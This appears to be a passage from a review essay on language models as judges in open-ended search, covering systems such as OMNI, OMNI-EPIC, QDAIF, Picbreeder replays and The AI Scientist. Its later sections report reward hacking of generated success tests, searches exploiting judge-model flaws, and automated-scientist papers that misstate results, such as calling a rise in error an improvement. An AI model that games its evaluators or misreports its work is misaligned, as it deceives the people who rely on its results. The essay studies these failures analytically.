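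If they are right, a program can call a model at every step for judgments much like those of Picbreeder's visitors. Gangloff notes that a language model is now the usual way of deciding whether a result is interesting. The harm a bad judgment does depends on what else in the search can overrule it.

### How OMNI chooses the next task

OMNI trains one agent on many tasks and repeatedly decides which of them it should practise next.

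1. At intervals, the program tests the agent on each task, records how often it succeeds, and corrects for how often an agent acting at random would succeed.
2. It keeps a running average of each success rate, and a second, slower average that lags behind the first. The gap between the two is the learning progress. OMNI enlarges this gap for tasks with low success rates, and ignores its sign, so a task that the agent is forgetting also counts.
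3. A language model receives a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well, and some examples of how to choose. It labels other tasks interesting or boring.
4. The program multiplies the sampling weight of every boring task by 0.001, rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1, and draws the next tasks.

Suppose learning progress gives four tasks the following weights:

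| Task | Weight from learning progress | Model's label | Share of practice without labels | Share of practice with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect 2 wood | 0.3 | Boring | 43% | 0.3% |
| Collect 3 wood | 0.3 | Boring | 43% | 0.3% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0.1 | Interesting | 14% | 99.4% |
| Collect a diamond | 0 | Interesting | 0% | 0% |

The label can all but remove a task from training, but it can't bring in a task on which the agent has made no measurable progress, such as the diamond. Wrongly labelling a task "boring" therefore does more harm than wrongly labelling one "interesting", because the agent will almost never practise the first task, while on the second it only wastes time on a dull skill that it can at least learn.

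### An easy test for the judge

Zhang and colleagues tried this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft where some tasks depend on others. They treated the game's 15 tasks unrelated to survival as interesting, then added 90 boring tasks and 1,023 placeholders for tasks far too hard for the agent. The program counted every attempt at a placeholder as a failure. They also tested in BabyAI, a small grid of rooms where the agent follows written instructions. Its 1,364 tasks were sequences of up to five instructions.

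The agent had learned a task if it succeeded in at least 20% of attempts. These are medians over ten runs:

| How the program chose tasks | Crafter tasks learned | Interesting Crafter tasks learned | BabyAI tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 8 |

OMNI's agent also learned a higher median number of boring Crafter tasks (about 68, against 46 with learning progress alone), although it rarely practised them. Presumably an agent that has learned a wide range of skills needs little extra training for boring tasks such as collecting a third piece of wood.

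These early results rely on labels from models that are now old, GPT-3 in Crafter and GPT-4 in BabyAI. The judgment was also easy. Zhang and colleagues made the boring tasks themselves, in the main experiment by changing a number, as in "collect N wood" for N from 2 to 10. A rule that ignored the number would have sorted those tasks correctly without any idea of what people find interesting.

The OMNI paper also reports two variations in Crafter. In one, the boring tasks were synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and in the other they were combinations, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". OMNI again beat both alternatives. Recognising synonyms takes some knowledge of language, but in every version the boring tasks were near copies of the interesting ones. The experiments show that a model can spot redundancy, but they hardly test whether it can tell a valuable new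 skill from a worthless new one, which the formulas could not do.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the model's labels with those of an oracle they built, and performance barely changed. This suggests that the model's labels were nearly as useful as the oracle's, but the oracle can only be as good as the researchers' own idea of what is interesting.

A third environment, a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, had no list of tasks to label, so GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote the code that recognised when the robot had completed them. OMNI's robot learned 13 tasks to a success rate above 60%, compared with 2 for learning progress and 0 for uniform sampling. But the other two methods drew their tasks from random combinations of object states, most of which were too hard, so the gap mainly shows that GPT-4 proposes sensible kitchen tasks.

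One of its proposals was to slice a potato with a knife. The code for that task requires a potato in view, then a knife in view, then a sliced potato, but it doesn't require the robot to have used the knife.

### OMNI-EPIC, where the model writes the test

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, gave the model much more to write. Each round goes as follows.

1. A language model reads several related tasks from the archive, some solved and some failed, and describes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
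2. The model turns the description into Python code for the world, the reward, the conditions that end an attempt, and a separate test of success. If the code doesn't run, the error messages go back to the model, up to five times.
3. Another model call compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive. If the verdict is that it isn't interestingly new, the program discards it.
4. A simulated robot trains on the task, starting from the controller that solved the most similar earlier task.
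5. If the robot passes the success test, the task enters the archive as solved. If it fails, the model revises the environment and the robot tries again. After a set number of attempts, the program files the task as failed.

Unlike OMNI, this method does not measure learning progress. Until the robot has trained on a task, the model can only estimate from the archive whether the task is learnable.

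In one run with training, the robots solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the model judge rejected one as uninteresting. The tasks often followed a sensible order. After robots crossed one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model proposed a bridge with both, and a robot crossed that too. When a robot failed on an obstacle course, the model wrote one with fewer obstacles.

Training takes a lot of computation, so Faldor and colleagues also made longer runs of 200 rounds in which they assumed that every task could be solved. In such runs, tasks from the full system covered more of a text-embedding space than tasks from versions without the archive or without the requests for interesting tasks. This is evidence that the full system writes more varied tasks, but it does not show what a robot could learn from them.

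OMNI-EPIC measures progress with Enhanced POET's count of new environments, but includes only tasks that a foundation model judges interesting. The full system scored significantly higher than the version without its interestingness prompts. This advantage is unsurprising, because the full system had already used a model to select tasks by nearly the same criterion.

### When the success test is wrong

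Faldor and colleagues print the code for one generated task, "Construction Site Cleanup". According to its description, the robot must pick up bricks, metal scraps and wooden planks, put each in the correct bin, and return to its starting point. But the robot can only wait, move forward or back, turn left or right, and jump, so it cannot pick anything up.

The code requires much less than the description does. It marks a piece as picked up once the robot has touched it, and as placed once that piece touches the right bin. The bins are solid blocks, so nothing fits inside them. A robot could complete the task by nudging every piece against the side of the right block, and a piece would stay "placed" even if the robot knocked it away again. The code can still run without errors. The task comes from a run without training, so no robot ever tried it.

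The effects of such mistakes depend on the design of the loop. If a test passes a robot that has failed, the archive records a skill that no robot has. The model may then propose a harder version of the task, and the next robot may start from a controller that never learned the easier one. When a test wrongly fails a robot, the model keeps simplifying a task the robot has already done, then records it as failed. Later proposals will tend to avoid that skill, even though the robot has it.

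Such errors may be fairly common. In a user study with 50 participants, people agreed with the success test in 72.7% of cases. Some of the disagreements may have been the participants' mistakes, but if the test was wrong in only half of them, about one in seven of its verdicts would be wrong.

Faldor and colleagues argue that the success test is less open to reward hacking than the reward function, because the robot doesn't train on it. That holds only if the test doesn't depend on the reward function. In the cleanup task, the test uses the "placed" marks that the reward function sets, so a robot trained on the reward would learn to exploit a mistake in those marks, and the test wouldn't detect it.

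Faldor and colleagues tried having a vision-language model watch the robot and judge whether it had succeeded, but they found the models of the time too inaccurate.

### QDAIF, where the model scores stories

Short stories have no equivalent of the physics simulator that stops a robot from driving through a wall. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) introduced QDAIF, a method that applies MAP-Elites to creative writing, with language models both generating and scoring the texts.

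To make a new story, the program shows a language model a few stories from the archive and has it write another. A second model then answers "yes" or "no" to whether the result is a high-quality story about a spy and a politician. It might also answer whether the story is a romance or a horror story. The quality score rises with the probability the model assigns to "yes" relative to "no", and the relative probabilities of "romance" and "horror" determine the story's cell in the archive.

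Besides the stories, Bradley and colleagues evolved opinions about eating vegetables, sorted from negative to positive. After 2,000 texts, QDAIF had a significantly higher QD-score than all the simpler methods in every one of these domains, as measured by the judging model. They then asked people to rate the texts and say which kind each one was:

| Method | QD-score from human ratings | Human rating of quality | Agreement on kind, person and model | Agreement on kind, two people |
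|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt every time | 0.77 | 4.1 | 80% | 87% |
| Same examples, shuffled | 0.70 | 3.5 | 70% | 67% |
| Random search | 0.61 | 3.3 | 73% | 60% |
| Search for quality only | 0.65 | 3.5 | 63% | 73% |
| QDAIF | 0.77 | 3.9 | 83% | 80% |

The last two columns support using a model to sort texts, since the model agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The evidence for the search itself is weaker. QDAIF's human score was nearly the same as that of a method that repeats one fixed prompt and does no searching, and people rated that method's texts somewhat higher. The study was also small. The raters were co-authors and colleagues, although they didn't know which method had produced each text, and they saw only selected texts from one run of each method.

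Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search was exploiting flaws in the judge model. Its quality scores roughly followed people's over most of the range, but the correlation dropped for texts it scored between 0.995 and 1. Those texts may contain wording that makes a "yes" more probable without making the story better. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's fooling images had shown the same pattern with an image classifier. The top range of scores is narrow, but it matters because MAP-Elites keeps the highest-scoring text in each cell, so a long search will push the archive towards such texts.

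Zhang and colleagues warned in *OMNI* that any model of interestingness will develop pathologies once a search optimises against it, and they proposed correcting the judge regularly with new human ratings. In Crafter, the search put little pressure on the judge, because the tasks came from a fixed list and could not evolve in response to its judgements. Bradley and colleagues suggest using several different models as judges, in the hope that their blind spots differ, but averaging three networks did not stop Nguyen's classifiers from being fooled.

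People still choose the kinds of story used in QDAIF, and a poor choice distorts the stories it produces. When the scale ran from "hero spy" to "hero politician", many stories focused on the hero and neglected what happened between the two characters.

A further experiment used GPT-4 to write poems, sort them by genre and tone, and rate them from 1 to 10. QDAIF reached a QD-score of 130, compared with 76 for the same number of poems written independently. Bradley and colleagues then told the model which genre and tone to aim for in each rewrite. This version did about as well as asking for a new poem of a random genre and tone each time, so much of its performance seems to come from specifying the genre and tone. GPT-4's ratings of the same poem never differed by more than a point, but consistent ratings aren't necessarily accurate.

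### ASAL, where the model measures resemblance

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes ASAL, a system that searches for artificial-life simulations, in which simple rules for cells or particles can produce patterns that look alive. ASAL passes pictures of each simulation to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP converts each picture into an embedding, and similar pictures get similar embeddings. ASAL uses these embeddings instead of a stated judgment from the model.

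ASAL can use these embeddings in three ways. It can look for a simulation that matches a written description, for a varied set of simulations, or for a single simulation that keeps producing something new. For the last of these, it compares each frame with the most similar earlier frame:

repetition = average over T of the highest similarity between frame T and any earlier frame

A lower repetition score is better. Suppose frame 2 has a similarity of 0.9 to frame 1, and frame 3 has a similarity of 0.5 to frame 1 and 0.7 to frame 2. The repetition score is then (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8. A frozen world scores 1, and a world that flips between two patterns scores close to 1 even though every frame differs from the one before.

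This applies novelty search's comparison with the past to the history of one simulation, using CLIP to produce the behaviour descriptor. The choice of descriptor could matter a lot for random static. Two frames of static differ in about half their pixels, so a pixel measure would count each frame as new. An image model may well give them similar descriptors, because both look like static.

Kumar and colleagues tested the measure on relatives of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells. Each rule in this family determines whether a cell will be alive at the next step, given whether it is alive now and how many of its eight neighbours are. There are 2 × 9 = 18 yes-or-no choices and so 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules, few enough to score them all. The Game of Life, which has fascinated people for decades, ranked in the top 5%. This result is encouraging, but the test is not very strict, since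 the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules.

To see whether CLIP mattered, they repeated the search for varied sets with another vision model, DINOv2, and with raw pixels. They judged the results from both vision models to be much closer to human ideas of diversity than those from pixels, with CLIP perhaps slightly ahead of DINOv2. They call this comparison qualitative, so it rests on how the pictures looked to them.

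The simulator guarantees that the pictures follow from the rules, but CLIP measures only what they look like. When Kumar and colleagues asked for "one cell" followed by "two cells", ASAL found a rule that turns the first picture into the second, which they interpret as self-replication. But a second blob could also appear without any copying. A simple check would be to run the rule for longer and see whether two cells become four.

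*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes ASAL++, which adds a second model, the small vision-language model Gemma-3, to propose new targets. ASAL then searches for a simulation that matches each target, using a different model to measure the match.

### What else can reject a candidate

These systems leave very different amounts to the model:

| System | What the model judges | What is independent of the model |
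|---|---|---|
| OMNI in Crafter and BabyAI | Which tasks are interesting | The game determines whether the agent succeeded |
| OMNI in the kitchen | Which tasks to add and what counts as completing them | The simulator reports the state of each object |
| OMNI-EPIC | Which tasks are learnable and interesting, and what counts as success | Python shows whether the code runs, and the simulator enforces the physics |
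| QDAIF | The quality and kind of each text | Nothing during the search, though people rated samples afterwards |
| ASAL | How closely a picture resembles other pictures or a description | The simulator determines which pictures a rule produces |

In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) give a video-language model recordings of a team of agents fighting battles in the game StarCraft, along with the team's win rate and a list of earlier tasks. The model recommends the next interesting battle, and a text-matching step converts its answer into one of the existing battles.

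Pantè and colleagues want the judging model to detect progress that success rates don't measure. In one recording, the team gained a clear advantage in numbers and then lost to the last remaining enemy. Its win rate was 0%, so a method based on learning progress would have had no grounds to continue. The model recommended more practice on the same battle, and the win rate rose to about 80%. Pantè and colleagues chose this example themselves, but they also report that their curricula were more effective than those from numerical scores or from the same system without video. Their approach addresses a weakness in OMNI, where an interesting task gets no practice until its success rate starts to change. Wins are still determined by the game's rules, so the win rate can be used to check the model's judgment of a team's promise.

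In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026), as in OMNI-EPIC, a foundation model writes practice environments in Python, but it has less to decide. The environments are levels for Craftax, a harder relative of Crafter. The program chooses which levels to build on and replay by their learnability score p(1 − p), where p is the agent's measured success rate, rather than by asking a model whether they are interesting. Each level's goal is a combination of achievements that the game already recognises, so the model reuses existing tests instead of writing its own.

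The resulting agents scored 17% higher on average than those from the strongest competing method, and won some late-game fights that agents trained by the earlier methods never won. They spent a fifth of their training on the full game, and mastering it is the curriculum's top-level objective. The search chooses which levels to build on using measured success rather than a model's judgment of what is interesting.

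## How closely model judges match human interest

OMNI assumes that a model trained on human writing has learned what people find interesting. One way to test this is to give a model a job that people once did and compare the results, as Earle and colleagues did with Picbreeder. They rebuilt the site, let vision-language models use it, and compared the resulting archive with a record of 9,758 images that human visitors had published, which included each image's ancestry.

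### Picbreeder with models as visitors

A session on the rebuilt site works much as it did on the original, except that an agent makes the choices. The agent first looks at 100 images from the archive (20 each from the top-rated, best new, most branched, latest and a random selection), then branches one of them or starts from scratch. It picks parents for 20 generations and can also turn colour on or off and set the mutation strength along the way. Finally, it publishes one image with a title.

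After every five publications, a fresh copy of the model rated a sample of the archive from 1 to 5. Ten agents, usually running Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked on the same archive in parallel. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions and so produced 2,000 images, and Earle and colleagues repeated every setting with six random seeds.

The researchers fixed the length of a session because agents that could choose when to stop published almost at once, and often treated each minor variation as worth sharing. The researchers gave the agents no target image, but instructed them to evolve images that "resemble familiar real-world objects". That is at least a partial definition of progress, although Sakana AI's summary of the work, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), says there was no explicit one. The replay therefore shows what models do with a loose goal.

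Earle and colleagues compared the archives on four measures. For semantic recall, a model finds the best match in the archive for each of 1,824 nouns, such as names of animals and tools. Visual coverage measures how widely the images spread in a model's embedding space. Semantic coverage does the same for one-sentence captions of the images, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tree balance measures how evenly the family tree branches and is low when agents keep returning to the same few parents.

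| Archive | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Agents, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Agents, a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| All choices random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

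By default, the agents produced more recognisable things than random selection did, but hardly more variety. Their archives contained dozens of near-copies of the same forms, including foxes and fishbones. The agents also kept branching from the same favourites. Making a quarter of their selections random gave more varied but somewhat less sharp images, and the agents still returned to their favourites when branching.

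Earle and colleagues found that people take larger steps between publications than agents do, and chose two cars to illustrate this. The published ancestors of the human-made car include a face, an eye and a frog. The agents' car came from an abstract bird by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, so most of its ancestors were already related to cars. If useful stepping stones rarely resemble what they lead to, as Stanley and Lehman argue, an agent that prefers small steps will miss many of them.

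Neither more memory nor a newer model reliably helped. An agent normally saw its current and previous step. When it saw ten previous steps, visual coverage fell to 0.512, and several runs filled up with near-photographic images of soda cans from above. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and tended to produce mushrooms repeatedly.

The replay did reproduce one attractive feature of the original. Agents running a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, evolved a skull, and changing single weights in its network altered the picture fairly smoothly. The skull that Kumar and colleagues had trained by gradient descent changed much more chaotically. However, the agents' skull had no weight that just opened the mouth, as the human-bred skull did. The comparison with the trained skull also mixes two differences, because the agents' network evolved and grew, while the other was trained by gradient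 descent with a fixed structure.

### High coverage from meaningless patterns

To make the agents less alike, Earle and colleagues had another model write 1,000 short personality traits, such as acting like a detective revisiting a cold case, and gave each session one at random. A pool of only ten traits backfired. For example, an agent looking for the red of terracotta clay kept finding its own work in the archive sample and filled part of the archive with almost identical red swatches.

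With 1,000 traits, an agent seldom found images that suited it and had to build on other agents' work. These archives had the highest semantic coverage of any setting (0.734, standard error 0.013), statistically indistinguishable from the human archive's. But 10 to 20% of their images were dense, mostly grey patterns that Earle and colleagues could not interpret. Such patterns were rare under other settings.

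The way coverage is calculated helps explain how both can be true. The program picks 100 captions that are far apart, draws a circle of the same size around each, and enlarges the circles until together they contain every caption in the archive. The final radius is the coverage score.

Suppose captions lie on a line and the program draws only two circles. An archive has three pictures of foxes, with captions at 0, 1 and 2, and one of a fishbone, with a caption at 10. The program centres its circles on 0 and 10, and a radius of 2 covers every caption. Now replace the fox at 2 with a meaningless pattern. The captioning model still has to describe it, and the caption lands at 5. The radius rises to 5, even though the new picture shows nothing that a person could name.

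Semantic recall doesn't reveal the problem either, because it uses only the best image for each noun. An archive can hold hundreds of meaningless images without lowering its score, as long as they don't displace the best ones. A reader who saw only the table would conclude that personalities did almost as well as people.

Earle and colleagues suspect that the patterns resemble the fooling images that deceive classifiers, and that agents with different preferences each interpret the same pattern as matching their own. They propose captioning one image many times to see whether the descriptions vary, but have not done so. They also don't report a coverage score that excludes the patterns, so some of the gain may be genuine.

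The search did not use the semantic coverage score, and nobody had told the agents to maximise it. The score was still a poor guide, perhaps because Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the images and wrote the captions. If the model classifies a pattern as meaningful when choosing images, it may well do the same when captioning them. A search that used semantic coverage as its evaluator would directly reward producing more such patterns.

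### Which theorems mathematicians single out

Model judges look better in mathematics. Gangloff studied Mathlib, a large library of theorems and proofs that the Lean proof assistant has checked. Contributors usually list a file's main results at the top, and these lists contain 3,205 theorems. Gangloff also looked at theorems on curated lists, such as one of 100 famous theorems, and at theorems that the library refers to by a name.

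Gangloff compared two ways of predicting these choices. In the first, the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rated how significant mathematicians would consider each result. The second was a weighted sum of measurable features, including the length of the statement and proof, the depth of the chain of earlier results behind the proof, and the number of subfields it draws from. He fitted the weights to mathematicians' choices in other files, whereas the language model had no such training.

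A score of 0.78 means that the method ranks a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same subfield 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Model judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Both combined | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The comparison was unfair to the judge because some of the features came from the proof, which the judge did not see. When Gangloff also showed it the proofs, the judge matched the features on main results and named theorems and did better than them on curated lists. He attributes the better performance on curated lists to the judge's knowledge of which results people teach and survey, which cannot be determined from a theorem's properties.

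The study also supports OMNI's assumption that people share a sense of what is interesting and that it can be learned. A single set of weights predicted the three kinds of choice 91% to 99% as well as separate sets did. Tastes did not seem to differ between subfields, although they differed slightly between individual authors.

Agreement at this level is useful for sorting a library but leaves a search with many dull candidates. Suppose that 1 candidate in 100 is interesting, and that the judge's scores for interesting and dull candidates form two bell curves of equal width. An agreement score of 0.76 then means that the centers of the curves are about one standard deviation apart. If a search produces 10,000 candidates and keeps those scoring at least two standard deviations above the average dull one, it keeps about 16 interesting candidates and 225 dull ones. Interesting candidates make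 up about 7% of those kept, up from 1% of those produced, and the dull ones that were kept also enter the archive as parents.

Gangloff tested whether the judge was recognising theorems it had read about, using 1,418 papers posted after the models' release. The task was to predict which results the authors would state in their introductions. Both the judge and the features did slightly better on these papers than on older ones, so they weren't relying on memory of the papers.

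Even so, success on new papers need not carry over to a search. Mathematicians had already judged every theorem in those papers worth proving and publishing, while a search has to judge candidates that nobody has filtered. Gangloff came closest to this situation by having a language model write dull variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out. With the most trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the original first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for a random choice. Features of the theorem and its proof did little better than chance once Gangloff excluded clues from the surrounding text, which had been written with the original theorem in mind.

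Definitions were even harder for the judge, which scored 0.549 at identifying a file's main ones. The best predictor was how much later work used them. Gangloff concludes that people value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible. A good new definition is therefore much like a stepping stone, so the judge is weakest at the task for which an open-ended search would need it most. Knowing the canon can't help it judge a definition that nobody has used yet. Gangloff suggests that an exploring program could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use.

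### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Judgments of a research proposal can be compared with the results of carrying it out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) studied judgments of proposals. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each, and had an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce ideas on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style. In a small check, experts did no better than guessing at telling the rewritten human and machine proposals apart.

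In 298 blind reviews, 79 experts rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones, and perhaps slightly less feasible.

The model also had to choose which of its ideas to submit. Si and colleagues tested it as a judge on pairs of conference papers rewritten as proposals, one accepted and one rejected, and it identified the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. This test may overstate the model's accuracy, since a proposal reconstructed from a finished paper can reflect the results of the experiments. When a researcher on the project picked 49 of the agent's ideas, only 17 were among the 49 that the model had picked.

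In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned each researcher a human's or a model's idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper each. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, reviewed the papers and code. The table gives average scores out of 10.

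| | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, after execution | Model's ideas, proposal | Model's ideas, after execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the model's ideas scored significantly higher than human ideas on every measure. After execution they scored lower on every measure, but with only 43 projects these differences were not significant. However, the model's ideas lost significantly more points than human ideas on all four measures. Their overall score fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for human ideas.

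A lower effectiveness score is easy to understand, because reviewers could now see whether the method had worked. But the novelty score for the model's ideas also fell by a point, although the methods had not changed. Si and colleagues attribute the gap partly to reviewers considering more factors once they had a finished project to judge. Scores for proposals mostly correlated only weakly with scores for the resulting projects. For the model's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

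All of these reviewers were human experts, so the results don't measure how well a model judges ideas. They do show that a proposal alone is poor evidence even for experts, and a model that scores proposals has the same evidence. A model that learned to agree perfectly with these experts would have preferred the wrong ideas about as often as they did. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) adds a reason to doubt models in particular, citing research in which model-written reviews concentrated on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than expert reviews did.

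The experiments covered small projects in one field. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, and newer ones may generate ideas that hold up better when carried out. But better ideas wouldn't make it easier to identify the good ones before someone has tried them.

### Thousands of outputs, few ideas

The agent in the 2024 study wrote 4,000 ideas for each of seven topics. Si and colleagues gave it the titles of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them. They then removed ideas whose text embeddings were too similar to another idea's, which left about 5%, or some 200 per topic. Running such a generator for longer mostly produces more duplicates.

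Farmer compared the variety in a model's recipes with the variety in human recipes from a website. He calculated how many independent directions the variation in each set spread over, using samples of equal size. A set that varied equally in exactly ten directions would score 10. The human recipes scored 53.7. The model's recipes scored 4.4 with one repeated request, 25.9 when the prompt included its earlier titles and 48.9 when it worked from themes, so prompting can recover much of the missing variety. The experiment used one model with random sampling turned off, which encourages repetition, and some of the variety in the human recipes may come from their formatting.

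Model judges sometimes fail to detect repetition, so they cannot always filter it out. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) had language models continue a story from one opening sentence for thousands of words. Every few hundred words, a program inserted the start of a new subject, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". Claude Opus 5 then rated short passages for surprise and for how well they connected distant parts of the text.

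When the program cycled through the same four insertions, the writing model often copied what it had written the last time the same one appeared. At the intervals where this was common, 65 to 80% of the passages after an insertion were mostly verbatim repetition. The judge was given only the 600 tokens (roughly 450 words) before each passage, which often didn't include the original. It rated the copies as surprising and especially as well connected. After Ono Filho excluded the copies, new subjects still raised surprise ratings by 1.2 to 1.4 points out of 10. But when the judge was given whole documents, it found that none developed into a coherent piece of writing.

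More variety does not guarantee a better top result, even with a reliable test. Ono Filho also had models write small programs for packing items into as few bins as possible, a task that a computer can score exactly. Inserting new directions tripled or quadrupled the number of different working programs but did not improve the best one.

*Moving the Mean Toward the Known Good, Not Beyond It* (Ono Filho, 2026) describes a small model trained repeatedly on its own best-scoring programs. In a replication, the model's average program improved, but none of its 432 working programs beat the standard packing rule for its test. A control model trained on a random sample of its own programs was worse on average, but 14 of its 529 working programs beat the rule by small margins. These preliminary results, from an independent researcher working on one problem, suggest that even a correct score can narrow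 a search when the model learns only from its highest-scoring programs.

### Agents that choose their own goals

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world where agents receive no task, unlike Picbreeder's agents, whose task was to make pictures. Twenty language-model agents start on a grid with scarce food. Each dies when it runs out of energy or after 100 time steps. Agents can move, talk, reproduce, give or steal energy, and leave written notes that others can read and edit.

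The researchers varied how much encouragement the instructions gave, with five runs of up to 3,000 steps for each version.

| Instructions | Average survival of the population (steps) | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Minimal guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Encouragement to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |

The agents encouraged to be creative wrote the most, but they neglected to gather food or reproduce and died out after little more than one lifetime. The other two populations lasted about equally long. Agents given a little guidance wrote more than twice as many notes as those given no encouragement, who produced some things but not many.

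In *TerraLingua*, most of the agents' notes were redundant under every condition. After the run, a Claude model compared each note with all earlier ones and scored its novelty from 0 to 5. About 0.4% of notes scored above 3 with minimal guidance, and about 1.6% did when food was plentiful. But agents with plentiful food built less on one another's notes. Their longest chain of notes derived from earlier notes averaged 102 links, compared with 175 under minimal guidance. *TerraLingua* therefore doesn't treat novelty alone as enough evidence of open-endedness, and also looks for long chains and growing complexity.

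Some notes were useful, such as the path markers one agent left that others later used to find food. The novelty score doesn't identify such notes, because it measures only how much a note differs from earlier ones. The message "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 because it was among the first.

Another note, which scored 4, announced an "Energy Sharing Hub" that agents could activate to transfer 10 energy. Notes in this world are only text, and agents have no action that activates them. At best, the note could prompt agents to hand over energy themselves. An agent could starve while waiting for the hub to work, but the simulator had no test that could mark the hub as a failure.

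## How automated-scientist pipelines choose and score research

An automated scientist is a pipeline of model calls that proposes research ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and often reviews them. Unlike the agents in *TerraLingua*, it can test an idea by experiment and find that it doesn't work. The best-known example, The AI Scientist, does research on machine learning, where experiments need only a computer. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced the first version, which modifies human-written code. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) followed with a version that writes code from scratch. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes both versions.

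The user gives the pipeline a topic but no target result. The research it keeps depends on a series of evaluators, each given only part of the work.

### Choosing an idea

The first version starts with a working program, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare, and one or two example ideas. A language model then builds a growing archive by proposing variations on the ideas already in it. For each new idea, the model writes a title, a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and scores its own idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.

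Lu and colleagues cite MAP-Elites as a source for their archive of ideas, but MAP-Elites tests each candidate, such as a walking robot, before adding it. Their model fills the archive before it runs any experiments, so later ideas can be variations on a plan that would have failed. The scores reflect only the model's own judgment of how attractive its proposals are, and Si and colleagues found that even experts' scores for proposals were poor predictors of how the finished projects turned out. Lu and colleagues also report that separate runs often produce very similar ideas.

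The model then searches the literature by sending up to ten queries to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and reading the abstracts that come back. The pipeline discards the idea if the model finds a paper that overlaps significantly with it. This is much like novelty search with the published literature as the archive, and it likewise doesn't assess whether a new idea is worth pursuing. The search can also miss a close match whose authors used different terms, so an idea that passes may not be new.

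### Experiments that have to run

In the first version, a coding assistant carries out up to five experiments per idea. When a program crashes, the assistant gets the error message and up to four more attempts. The second version grows a tree of experiments instead, in which each node goes through these steps:

1. A model writes a plan and the code for it, and Python runs the code. If it crashes, the pipeline marks the node as buggy.
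2. If the code runs, the pipeline plots the results and a vision-language model inspects the plots. A missing legend or a misleading graph also makes the node buggy.
3. The pipeline chooses which nodes to extend. With a fixed probability it picks a buggy one to repair. Otherwise a model picks a promising working node, based on its performance, its training curves and its plots.

The tree passes through four stages: a prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. At the end of each stage, a model picks the best node as the starting point for the next and drops the other branches. An experiment that looks poor at that point is not developed further, even if it would have been a useful stepping stone.

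Running a program in Python tests whether it executes, but as in OMNI-EPIC, the model also writes the code that measures success, so a program can run and still test the wrong thing. Lu and colleagues describe language-modelling experiments in which the system let information about upcoming text leak into the predictions. The code ran, and its scores were impressive because it had partly seen the text it was predicting.

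The second version also repeats its best experiments with different random seeds. This can expose results due to luck, but not a leak, which would affect every repetition in the same way.

### Writing up the results

One paper from the first version proposed a change to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Lu and colleagues compared its main table with the experiment logs and found that every number matched. But the paper also named a type of graphics processor that the experiments had not used, and it reported a "3.3% improvement" on one data set where the error had risen from 0.090 to 0.093.

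To spot the first mistake in the text, a reviewer would need to know which hardware the experiments ran on. Anyone who knows that a lower error is better can spot the second. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes a pipeline that extends an existing paper, notes more generally that AI reviewers that read only the manuscript could not tell if all its ablations were invented. It recommends also giving reviewers the code and result files.

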